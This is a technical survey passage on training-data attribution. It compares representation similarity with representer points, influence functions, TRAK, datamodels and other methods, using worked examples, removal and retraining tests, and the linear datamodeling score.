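The same factorization holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. Let $a^l$ be the input of layer $l$, and let $\delta^l$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that layer's output, which training computes by working backwards from the final error. The gradient for the layer's weights is $\delta^l (a^l)^{\top}$, and over all such layers the product of two gradients is

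$$\sum_l \big(\delta^l(q)\cdot\delta^l(z)\big)\,\big(a^l(q)\cdot a^l(z)\big)$$

In every layer, the dot product of two examples' gradients is a similarity of activations multiplied by a similarity of backpropagated errors. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) and *AlphaToken* (2026), a method for scoring individual tokens of a response, use this identity to compute the dot product without storing a full gradient.

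For language models, the deeper layers matter because the output layer treats every word as a separate class. In an invented example with a three-word vocabulary, the model gives "toxic" a probability of 0.5, "fine" 0.3 and "harmful" 0.2 after some text about painkillers and dogs. The query continues with "toxic". If a training text with the same probabilities also continues with "toxic", the product of the training signals is +0.38. If it continues with "fine", the product is −0.42. If it continues with "harmful", the text supports the same conclusion as the query, but the product is still −0.32 because "harmful" and "toxic" compete for probability in the output layer.

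Synonyms no longer count as competing answers once the error is passed back to the hidden state, where it becomes $W^{\top}s$, a combination of the three words' weight vectors. If "toxic" and "harmful" have the same weight vector $t$ and "fine" has the vector $f$, the error is $-0.3t+0.3f$ for both the query and the text that continues with "harmful". For the text that continues with "fine", it is $0.7t-0.7f$, which points in the opposite direction. Comparing errors at this level would therefore favour the veterinary note over the forum post even if the note and the model's answer use different words. Real synonyms have similar weight vectors at best, so their errors would agree less than in this example.

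Texts with many tokens require a further sum. A weight matrix processes every token, and its gradient for the whole text is the sum of one term per token. The product of two texts' gradients in a layer therefore runs over all pairs of tokens, with $t$ counting the tokens of the query and $u$ those of the training example:

$$\sum_{t}\sum_{u}\big(\delta_t(q)\cdot\delta_u(z)\big)\,\big(a_t(q)\cdot a_u(z)\big)$$

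*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), which uses Shapley values from game theory to divide credit among training examples, computes this sum from two tables, one for the errors and one for the activations. For texts of $T$ tokens and a layer with $d_1$ inputs and $d_2$ outputs, the tables take less memory than the gradients if $2T^2<d_1d_2$. With 500 tokens and 4,096 inputs and outputs, the tables together hold 500,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million for a single gradient.

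Mean-pooled RepSim with a dot product averages $h_t(q)\cdot h_u(z)$ over the same pairs of tokens, with every error product replaced by 1. Last-token RepSim uses only one pair. The model predicts many tokens in a document almost perfectly, such as articles, punctuation and the ends of familiar phrases. The errors from predicting them are very small, so these tokens add little to the gradient, but in a mean-pooled vector they count as much as the word that names the danger.

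### Representer points

In the last layer, restoring the training example's signal costs almost nothing, because $p-y$ comes from the same forward pass as the hidden state. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, provide a theoretical reason for doing so. Suppose the training objective includes a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$ on the weights of the last layer, and training over $n$ examples has reached a point where the gradient for $W$ is zero:

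$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i h_i^{\top}+2\lambda W=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad W=\sum_{i=1}^n\alpha_i h_i^{\top},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{y_i-p_i}{2\lambda n}$$

The trained weights are thus a weighted sum of the training examples' hidden states. Multiplying by the query's hidden state gives the model's outputs for the query:

$$W h(q)=\sum_{i=1}^n \alpha_i\,\big(h_i\cdot h(q)\big)$$

Yeh and colleagues call each term a representer value. It is the dot product that RepSim uses, weighted by the difference between the training example's label and the model's probabilities for that example. The values add up exactly to the model's output. For each class, training examples with that label have positive weights and the rest have negative weights.

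A negative value can explain why a model failed to give an answer. Yeh and colleagues describe an image classifier that labelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that most reduced its "antelope" output contained antelopes alongside other animals, but were labelled as the other animals. RepSim might retrieve the same images because they resemble the query, but it would not show that they had reduced the "antelope" output.

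In the worked example, the representer values for label 1 are proportional to 0.09 for A, 1.28 for B and −2.19 for C. They rank the examples in the same order as the gradient products because the missing factor, the query's signal, is the same for every training example. With more than two classes, the orders can differ because each representer value concerns a single class, while the gradient product combines all of them.

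Most networks do not meet the theorem's conditions exactly, so for an existing model, Yeh and colleagues keep the hidden states fixed and retrain only the last layer, with the penalty, to reproduce the model's original outputs. The retraining took less than a minute for an image network trained on CIFAR-10, and the reconstructed outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes that the method is more numerically stable than influence functions but depends only on the final hidden representation. If a training example mainly changed how the earlier layers represent the query, its representer value does not reflect that change.

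Scores that sum exactly to a prediction also don't show how the prediction would change without a given example. Suppose two training points both have input 1, but one has label 1 and the other has label 0. Ridge regression fits a single weight $w$ by minimising the squared errors plus $\lambda w^2$. With $\lambda=1$, the weight is 1/3, so the prediction for a query with input 1 is also 1/3. The method of Yeh and colleagues, applied to this loss, weights the errors and assigns the points scores of 2/3 and −1/3. Bacha and George use a different decomposition of ridge regression, which weights the labels instead and assigns scores of 1/3 and 0. Both sets of scores sum to the prediction. Removing the second point and refitting the model raises the prediction to 1/2, so the point had lowered it by 1/6, which neither decomposition gives.

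### What the inverse Hessian adds

Influence functions contain both signals and also account for the rest of the training set. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, write out the formula for logistic regression and compare it with plain similarity. In the notation used here, with positive scores for helpful examples, it is

$$\tau_{\mathrm{IF}}(q,z)=s(q)\,s(z)\;h(q)^{\top}H^{-1}h(z)$$

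*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* uses a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s, with the pixel values of each image in place of $h$. For one test image of a 7, it computes the influence of the training images, then recomputes it with parts of the formula missing. Without the training signal, many images that should score close to zero receive high scores. Without the inverse Hessian, every 7 appears helpful and every 1 harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images cannot be negative either. Under the full formula, however, many of the 7s are harmful. The same limitation applies to hidden states taken after a ReLU, a function that many neural networks use to set negative activations to zero.

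Extending the worked example shows how an example with the right label can do harm. Suppose that the two entries of the hidden state tend to rise and fall together across the training set, and that the Hessian, up to scale, is

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.95\\0.95&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The term $h(q)^{\top}H^{-1}h(z)$ is then 12.3 for A, −1.54 for B and 5.69 for C. B's score changes from +0.344 to −0.302, so B goes from being the most helpful example to being a harmful one.

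The reason is that most training examples have two large entries or two small ones. Raising both weights would change the outputs for all of these examples and increase their loss. Increasing the second weight and reducing the first raises the output for B with the smallest increase in that loss. This works for B because its second entry is larger, but it lowers the output for the query, whose first entry is larger. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points. A score computed from only the query and one training example cannot include this resistance, whether it compares hidden states or gradients.

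### Which question a similarity score answers

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, ask for which counterfactual question a similarity score would be exactly right. They keep the vectors $\phi$ fixed and consider a model whose output is $f_w(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. They then take one gradient step of size $\eta$ on an auxiliary loss, $-f_w(z)$, which falls whenever the output for the training example rises, whatever the example's label. The result is

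$$w'=w+\eta\,\phi(z),\qquad f_{w'}(q)-f_w(q)=\eta\,\phi(q)\cdot\phi(z)$$

This is exact because the output is linear in $w$. Cosine similarity works the same way if the vectors are first scaled to length 1. In the worked example, a step on C's auxiliary loss raises the query's output by 2.55 times the step size, but a step on C's actual training loss lowers it by 2.19 times the step size, because C's label is 0.

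An influence score depends on three choices: which behaviour to measure, what change to make to the training data or objective, and how the model responds to that change. Li and colleagues call a difference in any of these a specification mismatch. Approximation error arises when a method estimates the intended quantity inaccurately. The two problems have different remedies. A longer vector or a more exact search index may reduce errors in a similarity score, but the score still does not depend on labels.

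One experiment tested the distinction with a logistic regression model trained on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. The model has a single optimum, so many of the competing quantities can be computed accurately. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, measured how well the resulting rankings agreed. Measuring the query's logit instead of its loss reduced τ to 0.408. Increasing an example's weight by a tiny amount instead of removing it changed the ranking little (τ = 0.980), but a much larger increase lowered τ to 0.771. The biggest difference was between a single gradient step and the inverse-Hessian response (τ = 0.043), which shows that gradient products and influence functions can give almost unrelated rankings even in a simple model.

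Approximation error behaved differently. Li and colleagues fixed all three choices and compared a gradient-based estimate of the change in loss with the actual change. The two agreed closely for small steps and less closely as the steps grew. For the logit, which is linear in the weights, agreement stayed high even for larger steps.

The reinterpretation of similarity is mathematically correct but does little to justify the method. One can invent a question to fit many formulas, and developers do not train classifiers to raise an output regardless of the label. The derivation is more useful for showing what RepSim would need to answer the usual question.

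### Adding the missing signals

Li and colleagues then added the training signal, the behaviour signal, or both to RepSim and tested how well each version found deliberately corrupted training examples. The behaviour signal is the derivative of the measured behaviour with respect to the model's output for the query, which equals $p-y$ if the behaviour is the loss. They report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 if all the corrupted examples rank first and roughly their share of the data if the order is random.

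The first experiment used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. RepSim scored 0.218, barely above chance. Adding the training signal, which turns RepSim into a representer-point score, raised this to 0.337 and increased the share of wrong labels in the top tenth of the ranking from 22% to 43%. Adding only the behaviour signal brought the score to 0.224 at most, and using both signals was no better than using the training signal alone. One would expect these results if the main problem is that RepSim ignores the labels. Adding the training signal closed only part of the gap to the best gradient method in the same study, which scored 0.602.

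The second experiment used the language model Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 school science questions with explanations. The answer was wrong in 500 training examples, and the explanation belonged to a different question in another 500. The table shows the AUPRC for finding each group, and the combined score uses its best variant and layer.

| Score | Wrong answers | Mismatched explanations |
|---|---|---|
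| Random order | about 0.10 | about 0.10 |
| RepSim | 0.100 | 0.102 |
| RepSim with both signals | 0.984 | 0.509 |

For wrong answers, the combined score beat every full gradient method in the study, the best of which reached about 0.94. For mismatched explanations, gradient similarity did better, with 0.596. These comparisons somewhat favour the combined score, because the table gives its best result from several layers and two ways of scaling the signals. Outside the last layer, the choice of layer and scaling hardly mattered for wrong answers, where every variant scored above 0.97, but scores for mismatched explanations ranged from 0.359 to 0.509.

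Li and colleagues conclude that neither signal is enough for the language model, because either one alone reduced the score for wrong answers to 0.052 outside the last layer. But a list that ranks all 500 wrong answers below the other 4,500 examples also scores 0.052. A single signal therefore seems to have separated the wrong answers almost perfectly but ranked them in reverse, and the second signal may mainly have corrected the direction. The training signal and the behaviour signal, each used alone, also gave identical results at every layer, which is surprising for two different quantities and makes it hard to say what each contributed.

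The choice of layer had a large effect once the signals were included. The highest score for wrong answers came from layer 32, and the highest for mismatched explanations came from layer 24. Layer 35, the last one, scored only 0.320 for wrong answers and 0.116 for mismatched explanations. Without rescaling the signals, the last layer reached 0.557 for wrong answers, still far below the other layers. RepSim alone scored the same at all four layers tested, so comparing layers without the signals would not have revealed the difference.

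This makes it harder to improve RepSim for a language model without much extra computation. In the last layer, computing the signals takes little more than the forward pass that produces the hidden states, but at layer 24 or 32 it requires a backward pass through all the layers above for every training example. The search can still use vectors about as long as a hidden state.

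## Tests that remove data and retrain the model

Li and colleagues showed that a corrected RepSim score can find wrong answers in a training set, but not that those answers changed what the model learned. Measuring that requires changing the training data and retraining the model. Leave-one-out retraining removes one example at a time, which takes a lot of compute and usually produces a tiny effect, so researchers test attribution methods on groups of examples instead. They either delete the examples that a method ranks highest and retrain, or train on random subsets and check whether the method's scores predict the results. Similarity has done reasonably well in several deletion experiments, but very badly at predicting the results of training on random subsets.

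### Removing the highest-ranked examples

For one query and one attribution method, a removal test has five steps:

1. Train the model on the full dataset and record its output on the query, such as the probability of the class it predicts.
2. Score every training example for that query and sort the scores.
3. Delete the $k$ examples with the highest scores.
4. Retrain on the rest, preferably with several random seeds, and average the new outputs.
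5. Subtract the original output from the new one.

A large drop means that the method found examples the prediction depended on. Some researchers instead increase $k$ until the model gets the query wrong, then compare how many examples each method had to remove.

These tests need a control because deleting several hundred pictures of cats makes a network less likely to answer "cat", whichever pictures are deleted. Ilyas et al. and Bae et al. therefore include a baseline that removes random training examples from the same class as the query.

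Each method deletes different examples, so each needs its own retrained models. Bae and colleagues used 100 test cases, six values of $k$ and three random seeds, which requires up to 1,800 training runs per method.

The test covers only the top of the ranking. In the dog and ibuprofen example, a similarity score might put the forum post first and the veterinary note second. One of these documents supported the warning and the other opposed it, so the effects of removing both would partly cancel. A method that ranked only supporting documents at the top would produce a larger fall.

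### Early results with BERT

In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran a removal test on their two BERT classifiers. One predicted the sentiment of film reviews from SST-2. The other was trained on 10,000 examples from MNLI to predict which of three logical relations held between two sentences. For each of 50 test cases, they removed the top 50 or top 500 training examples and measured the average change in the probability of the class the model originally predicted.

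| Method | SST-2, 50 removed | SST-2, 500 removed | MNLI, 50 removed | MNLI, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.028 | −0.021 | −0.039 | −0.029 |
| RepSim, Euclidean | −0.028 | −0.540 | −0.102 | −0.266 |
| RepSim, cosine | −0.072 | −0.430 | −0.088 | −0.306 |
| RepSim, dot product | −0.059 | −0.513 | −0.106 | −0.273 |
| Influence function | −0.054 | −0.526 | −0.042 | −0.407 |
| Relative influence | −0.071 | −0.537 | −0.068 | −0.347 |
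| Gradient dot product | −0.058 | −0.516 | −0.022 | −0.446 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.082 | −0.528 | −0.030 | −0.279 |
| Representer points | −0.114 | −0.490 | −0.002 | −0.230 |

On SST-2, removing 500 examples chosen by Euclidean similarity lowered the probability by 0.540, compared with 0.526 for influence functions and 0.021 for random removal. The random results had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between methods mean little.

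On MNLI, the ranking of the methods depends on how many examples are removed. With 50 removed, all three versions of RepSim beat every gradient method. With 500 removed, the gradient dot product reached −0.446 and influence functions −0.407, while cosine similarity, the best of the similarity scores, reached −0.306. The nearest neighbours may include a few important examples while the lower ranks contain many that are merely similar, but the experiment did not test this.

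The comparison somewhat favours similarity because the gradient methods used only the last linear layer, and therefore the same hidden states. Pezeshkpour and colleagues also report no control that removes random examples of the predicted class. Nearest neighbours in the last layer mostly belong to that class, and 500 examples would be about 15% of one class in an evenly divided MNLI sample. Some of the fall may therefore come from having fewer examples of the class rather than from losing those particular examples.

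A second experiment in the same paper examined a known flaw in classifiers trained on MNLI. These classifiers tend to predict that one sentence follows from another if the two share most of their words. For example, they may predict that "the lawyer thanked the judge" implies "the judge thanked the lawyer". The researchers selected test cases from HANS, a dataset built to expose this shortcut, in which the model wrongly predicted that the second sentence followed from the first. If the shortcut came from training pairs that share many words, a good attribution method should retrieve such pairs.

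The average overlap in the ten highest-ranked training pairs was 0.57 for Euclidean RepSim and 0.56 for cosine RepSim, compared with 0.40 for random pairs. Influence functions scored 0.44, but relative influence and gradient cosine, which divide out the length of the gradient, both scored 0.56. Embedding similarity with sentence-BERT, an encoder not trained on the task, scored between 0.39 and 0.41, no better than chance.

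The difference between the two kinds of similarity is plausible. An encoder built to compare meanings is unlikely to place two sentence pairs close together just because the sentences within each pair share words. The trained classifier used word overlap to make its decisions, so its hidden states reflect that overlap. The experiment tested whether RepSim could find a suspected cause, but it did not measure the effect of that cause by removing the retrieved pairs and retraining the model.

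### How many images a prediction depends on

A year later, Ilyas and colleagues asked how many training images they had to remove before a network misclassified a given test image. For each of 300 CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the training images with the largest datamodel weights, in groups of 10 to 1,280. They trained 20 networks on each reduced dataset and counted the test image as misclassified if its average margin was negative. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes.

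For 20% of the test images, removing fewer than 40 training images chosen with datamodels was enough to flip the prediction. The baselines included RepSim, influence functions, TracIn and random removal within the class, and the best of them needed more than 600 images to reach the same share. The baseline estimates were also less reliable. Retraining without the images each method had identified flipped the prediction for over 90% of test images with datamodels, but for only 60% with the baselines.

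In this experiment, RepSim was the Euclidean distance between last-layer hidden states. Cosine and Mahalanobis distance (which corrects for correlations between vector entries) gave about the same results, while the dot product did worse. In a direct comparison of how far the margin fell, TracIn was the best baseline and RepSim was second.

Ilyas and colleagues averaged the RepSim rankings of up to 1,000 networks, and the size of the effect did not noticeably change. They ran this test because a datamodel summarises 300,000 networks and might have outperformed RepSim only because averaging removes the quirks of individual training runs. RepSim's weakness therefore came from what last-layer distance measures, rather than from noise in estimating it.

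### Predicting the results of training on random subsets

The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests the scores of all training examples at once. Researchers draw $m$ random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of the training set, all of the same size, and train one or more models on each. For every subset, they add up the attribution scores of the examples it contains and treat the sum as a prediction of the model's output on the query:

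$$g_\tau(q,S_j)=\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\tau(q,z_i)$$

The LDS is the Spearman correlation, written $\rho$, between the predictions and the actual outputs:

$$\mathrm{LDS}(\tau,q)=\rho\Big(\big\{f(q,\theta^\star(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^m,\ \big\{g_\tau(q,S_j)\big\}_{j=1}^m\Big)$$

Spearman correlation compares only rankings. It is 1 if the subsets have the same order by predicted output as by actual output, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The final score is the average correlation over many queries. Park and colleagues used 100 subsets, each with half the training data, trained five models on each subset and averaged over 2,000 queries. The same 500 models can be used to test every attribution method.

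An invented training set contains four documents: the veterinary note, the forum post, a leaflet on ibuprofen poisoning and the bread recipe. Their cosine similarities with the query are 0.7, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The output is the log-probability of the model's warning after training on two of the four documents.

| Subset | Output after training | Rank | Sum of cosines | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
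| Note and leaflet | −1.5 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Leaflet and recipe | −2.4 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 |
| Note and forum post | −2.7 | 3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| Forum post and recipe | −3.9 | 4 | 1.0 | 3 |

With $d_j$ as the difference between the two ranks of subset $j$, the correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_j d_j^2}{m(m^2-1)}=1-\frac{6\,(1+4+4+1)}{4\times 15}=0$$

The cosines have no predictive value here, although they correctly separate the three relevant documents from the recipe. The failure is due entirely to the sign of the forum post's score. If the score were −0.9 instead of 0.9, the sums would be 1.2, 0.6, −0.2 and −0.8, in the same order as the outputs, and the LDS would be 1.

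### Why cosine scores do badly on this measure

The cosine similarity of two hidden states is usually positive, and often strongly so. A harmful document that resembles the query therefore gets a high score, even though it should score lower than an irrelevant document. Bae and colleagues note that representation-based methods do not distinguish harmful examples from helpful ones. Ilyas and colleagues left RepSim out of an experiment on harmful examples because they saw no obvious way to identify such examples with a distance measure.

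Subtracting a constant does not solve the problem. If every cosine in the example falls by 0.5, some become negative, but each subset contains two documents, so every sum falls by 1 and the order of the subsets stays the same. The recipe would then have the lowest score, −0.4, and the forum post would still have the highest. The LDS depends on how harmful examples score relative to irrelevant ones.

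Sums of cosines also have no natural scale, so a sum of 1.6 does not correspond to any particular change in probability. A datamodel's weights, by contrast, are in the units of the margin, so one can estimate how many images a prediction depends on by adding up the largest weights until their sum exceeds the margin. Ilyas and colleagues found that these estimates agreed closely with estimates from retraining. The LDS does not penalize the lack of scale, because it compares only ranks, for one query at a time and with subsets of equal size. If the subsets had different sizes, the largest subset would nearly always have the highest sum of cosines, whatever it contained.

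A less obvious difficulty is that the LDS gives weight to examples far down the ranking. Suppose each training example $z_i$ adds a fixed amount $w_i$ to the output whenever it is present. Across random subsets of equal size, the ordinary correlation between predicted sums and outputs is then the same as the correlation between scores and true effects across the whole training set:

$$\mathrm{corr}=\frac{\sum_i(\tau_i-\bar\tau)(w_i-\bar w)}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\tau_i-\bar\tau)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i(w_i-\bar w)^2}}$$

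where $\bar\tau$ and $\bar w$ are averages over all training examples. The LDS uses ranks, but with many examples the result is similar.

Suppose only 100 of 50,000 training images affect the query, all equally. A similarity score gives each of those 100 a value of 0.9 and spreads the other 49,900 evenly between 0 and 0.8. The score would do perfectly in a removal test with $k=100$, since the test would delete exactly the images that matter. But its correlation with the true effects is only about 0.10, because most of the variation in the scores is noise among the 49,900 irrelevant images. Setting all the lower scores to zero would raise the correlation to 1.

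TRAK sets small scores to zero, which Park and colleagues found improved the LDS on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes of images. For ImageNet, they kept 1,000 nonzero scores per query. Neither they nor Bae and colleagues describe this step for their RepSim baselines, so it may explain part of the gap between RepSim and TRAK.

### Scores for similarity and for gradient methods

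Park and colleagues gave RepSim a way to mark harmful examples. Their version is the dot product of last-layer hidden states, with a positive sign if the training example has the same label as the query and a negative sign if not. They tested it with image classifiers and with a BERT model that decides whether a passage answers a question, and it still made no meaningful predictions. Cosine similarity performed about the same. The lack of negative scores therefore only partly explains RepSim's poor results, although a sign based on labels is a crude correction, since many images with the query's label are harmful.

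Experiments on TRAK suggest what else similarity baselines lack. On a version of CIFAR-10 with only cats and dogs, TRAK had an LDS of 0.499. Without the factor that reduces the scores of examples the model already classifies confidently, the LDS fell to 0.391. Without the matrix $(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}$, which accounts for the rest of the training set much as an inverse Hessian does, it fell to 0.056, so plain products of gradients are also poor predictors, even when computed from the whole network.

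Park and colleagues also replaced the gradients in TRAK's formula with last-layer hidden states and kept the rest unchanged. Averaged over 100 models, this version had an LDS of 0.198 for cats and dogs (0.516 with gradients), 0.120 for all of CIFAR-10 (0.413) and 0.195 for the BERT model (0.589). It beat the earlier gradient-based baselines on all three. With only one model, the correlation was 0.006. Hidden states therefore contain some information about influence, but a plain dot product or cosine from a single model does not recover it.

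In 2024, Bae and colleagues published exact figures for RepSim with cosine similarity. They trained a small network on about a tenth of FashionMNIST and computed each method's scores from one trained model and from ten. Their own method, Source, follows training in a few segments and estimates how each example's effect carries forward to the end. Downsampling estimates an example's influence by retraining models and comparing the average output of those trained with the example to the average output of those trained without it.

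| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| RepSim, cosine | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Source | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Downsampling, 512 retrained models | – | 0.11 |

The margin of error for RepSim was 0.02, so its score is barely distinguishable from zero. Using ten models helped TRAK and influence functions a great deal but hardly helped RepSim, as in the experiment with 1,000 averaged rankings. TRAK scored modestly with a single model, so a method with a strong theoretical connection to retraining can do poorly if its estimates are noisy.

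How gradient methods compare also depends on how far training has gone. When Bae and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training labels and stopped after three passes through the data, TracIn did better than influence functions, which assume that training has reached an optimum, though Source still did better than both.

All these results are for models that are small by 2026 standards. The largest in the study was GPT-2, with 120 million parameters. A language model with billions of parameters is too expensive to retrain 500 times, so later work has mostly applied the LDS to fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues, for example, did this in 2025 to evaluate an encoder they had trained for attribution.

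### A removal test on CLIP

A method with a low LDS could still pick good top examples, so Park and colleagues also ran a removal test on CLIP models trained on MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They asked which training pairs had taught the model to match a particular image with its caption. The similarity baseline averaged two cosines, one between the images and one between the captions. For 100 image-caption pairs, they removed the top-ranked training pairs, retrained ten times and measured how far the similarity between the target image and its caption fell.

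Removing the 400 pairs with the highest TRAK scores, less than 0.5% of the training set, lowered the similarity by 0.36. Removing the 400 nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11, and removing the examples chosen by TracIn had no significant effect. These falls are fractions of the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles of all image-caption similarities in the dataset.

Removing the nearest neighbours therefore had a real effect, but less than a third as large as removing the examples TRAK selected. One target was a photograph of giraffes with a caption that did not name them. All its nearest neighbours showed giraffes, while many of the examples TRAK selected showed other species and had captions containing the phrase "a couple of animals". Another target's nearest neighbour, a picture of a polar bear, had a negative TRAK score. CLIP learns to match an image with its own caption and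 not with others, so training on a similar image with a different caption may weaken the match between the target image and its caption.

The TRAK scores took a lot of compute, since they came from 100 trained models. Similarity did beat TracIn, which uses gradients. Park and colleagues also tested a language model on facts. Removing the passages that a word search matched to each fact again had a much smaller effect than removing the passages TRAK selected.

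### Self-supervised features

Singla, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *A Simple and Efficient Baseline for Data Attribution on Images*. They ranked training images by embedding similarity, using a single encoder trained by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. On removal tests, this method rivalled datamodels and related methods that require training many classifiers, up to hundreds of thousands.

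The successes on removal tests and the low LDS results can both be correct, and the choice of test explains part of the conflict between them. A method scores well on a removal test if it finds a few hundred helpful images, regardless of how it orders the remaining tens of thousands. In the invented example with 100 important images, the same ranking was perfect on a removal test but had a correlation of only 0.10 on random subsets.

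Near-duplicates, which already distort leave-one-out scores, add to the difference between similarity-guided removal tests and random-subset tests. Suppose any one of ten near-identical photographs is enough to teach a network to recognise an unusual kind of aeroplane. A removal test guided by similarity deletes all ten, and the retrained network no longer recognises the aeroplane. A random half of the training set omits all ten only about once in 1,000 draws, so with 100 random subsets each photograph will seem to have little influence. Larger subsets make this worse because they are even less likely to omit every copy.

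The choice of test cannot fully explain the results, because Ilyas and colleagues also used a removal test on the same dataset, and RepSim did far worse than datamodels. The type of embedding is a likely reason. A self-supervised encoder is trained without class labels, so it may preserve differences in pose, background and colour that the last layer of a classifier discards.

An image's influence on a model depends partly on the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues used datamodels fitted to one type of network to predict the effect of removing images on another, larger type. The predictions became less accurate but remained informative. If similar networks trained on the same images depend on many of the same examples, an encoder can identify some of those examples without using the model under study.

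The search procedure also affects the results. Bae and colleagues point out that Singla and colleagues searched for the smallest set of training images whose removal flips a prediction by bisection, repeatedly halving the range of possible sizes, while Ilyas and colleagues tested a fixed series of sizes and averaged over more random seeds. With few seeds, a borderline prediction may flip by chance, and a search that stops at the first flip would then underestimate the number of images needed. A fair comparison between self-supervised features and last-layer states would use the same queries, group sizes and number of seeds for both.

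### Image generators

For models that generate images, the usual similarity baseline is the cosine between the CLIP vector of the generated picture and that of each training picture. *Diffusion Attribution Score* (2024), which introduces the gradient-based method DAS, and the work on GUDA, a method from January 2026, both use this baseline. Like other forms of embedding similarity, it does not depend on the model under study. A generated picture has no correct class whose probability could fall after training images are removed, so researchers have to choose another measurement, such as the generator's loss on the picture. A training image that looks similar to the picture does not necessarily lower that loss. The experiment on MS COCO gives some reason for caution about CLIP neighbours, but it tested a model that matches images with captions rather than one that generates images.

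### Noise in the retrained models

If the variation between random seeds is large compared with the effect of changing the data, even a perfect attribution method gets a low score. Let $\sigma_S$ be the standard deviation of the true average output across subsets and $\sigma_\xi$ the standard deviation across seeds. With $R$ models per subset, the highest correlation any method can expect is

$$\rho_{\max}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{\sigma_\xi^2}{R\,\sigma_S^2}}}$$

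If the variation across seeds is three times the variation across subsets, the ceiling is about 0.32 with one model per subset, 0.60 with five and 0.96 with 100. Bae and colleagues trained between five and 100 models per subset, depending on the task, and the measured scores of the better methods rose with the number of models. An LDS of 0.4 in one study may therefore be better than 0.5 in another. Within a single study, every method faces the same retrained models, so noise cannot explain why RepSim scored 0.03 and Source 0.46.

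These tests remove groups of examples mainly because removing one example changes the output so little that the variation between seeds hides it. When Bae and colleagues used subsets that left out only one example, the correlations dropped sharply for every method, including their own. If the variation between seeds is 30 times the effect, the highest possible correlation is only 0.32, even with 100 models per subset. Ilyas and colleagues saw the same problem in removal tests, where the results matched their predictions much more closely when they retrained 20 networks instead of one.

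Noise also affects the attribution scores, as downsampling shows. Downsampling uses real retraining and is directly connected to counterfactual influence, yet its LDS on FashionMNIST was only 0.11. It uses 512 models to estimate the influence of each of several thousand training examples, and the presence or absence of the other examples adds noise to every estimate. A low LDS can therefore come from measuring the right quantity imprecisely or from measuring the wrong quantity. Averaging did not help RepSim, which suggests that RepSim measures the wrong quantity.

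The LDS also assumes that the effects of examples are additive. This suits datamodels, which are sums by construction, and TRAK, which Park and colleagues designed with the LDS in mind, but it suits redundant or complementary examples less well. For example, one document may identify a tablet as ibuprofen and another may say that ibuprofen is toxic to dogs. If the two support an answer only in combination, separate scores cannot fully represent their effect.

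Deleting data is only one possible intervention. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) examines reweighting, which makes selected examples count for more or less during training. Reweighting examples chosen by influence functions often had barely more effect than reweighting random ones. RepSim roughly matched influence functions in the 2021 BERT experiments, but this is not evidence that similarity works where influence functions are themselves close to random selection. Comparisons with random examples of the same class, or with a method that has succeeded on the same intervention, are more informative.

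## Tests that look for planted or labelled training examples

A planted-data test usually needs only one training run, while retraining tests, which measure influence directly, need dozens or hundreds. Researchers add examples of a known kind to the training set, such as harmful answers or wrong labels, train the model, and choose queries that show the behaviour those examples should produce. They then check how highly an attribution method ranks the planted examples. Some versions instead use the dataset's existing labels and check how highly the method ranks examples from the query's class. RepSim has had both its best and its worst results on tests of this kind.

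### Measures of success

Suppose a training set of ten examples contains three marked ones, and a method ranks them first, third and sixth for a query. Li and colleagues (2024) used "accuracy" to mean the share of queries for which the highest-ranked example is marked, so this query counts as a success. The coverage rate is the share of marked examples that appear in the top $c$ places, where $c$ is the number of marked examples. Here the top three places contain two of the three marked examples, so the coverage rate is 0.67.

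AUPRC depends on the whole ranking. The usual estimate goes down the list, stops at each marked example, notes what share of the examples so far are marked, and averages these shares:

$$\mathrm{AUPRC}\approx\frac{1}{c}\sum_{k\in M}\frac{m_k}{k}$$

Average precision is the mean of $m_k/k$ over the ranks $k$ in $M$, where $M$ is the set of ranks that marked examples occupy and $m_k$ is the number of marked examples among the first $k$. If the three marked examples are at ranks 1, 3 and 6, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6)/3, or 0.72.

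In a large training set, the score of a random ranking on each of the three measures is about equal to the share of examples that are marked. A coverage rate of 50% is therefore no better than chance if half of the examples are marked, but a strong result if only 1% are.

### Harmful answers, task types and triggers

Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. They compared RepSim, based on the last token's state in the final layer, with the plain dot product of gradients and with two approximations of the influence function, LiSSA and DataInf.

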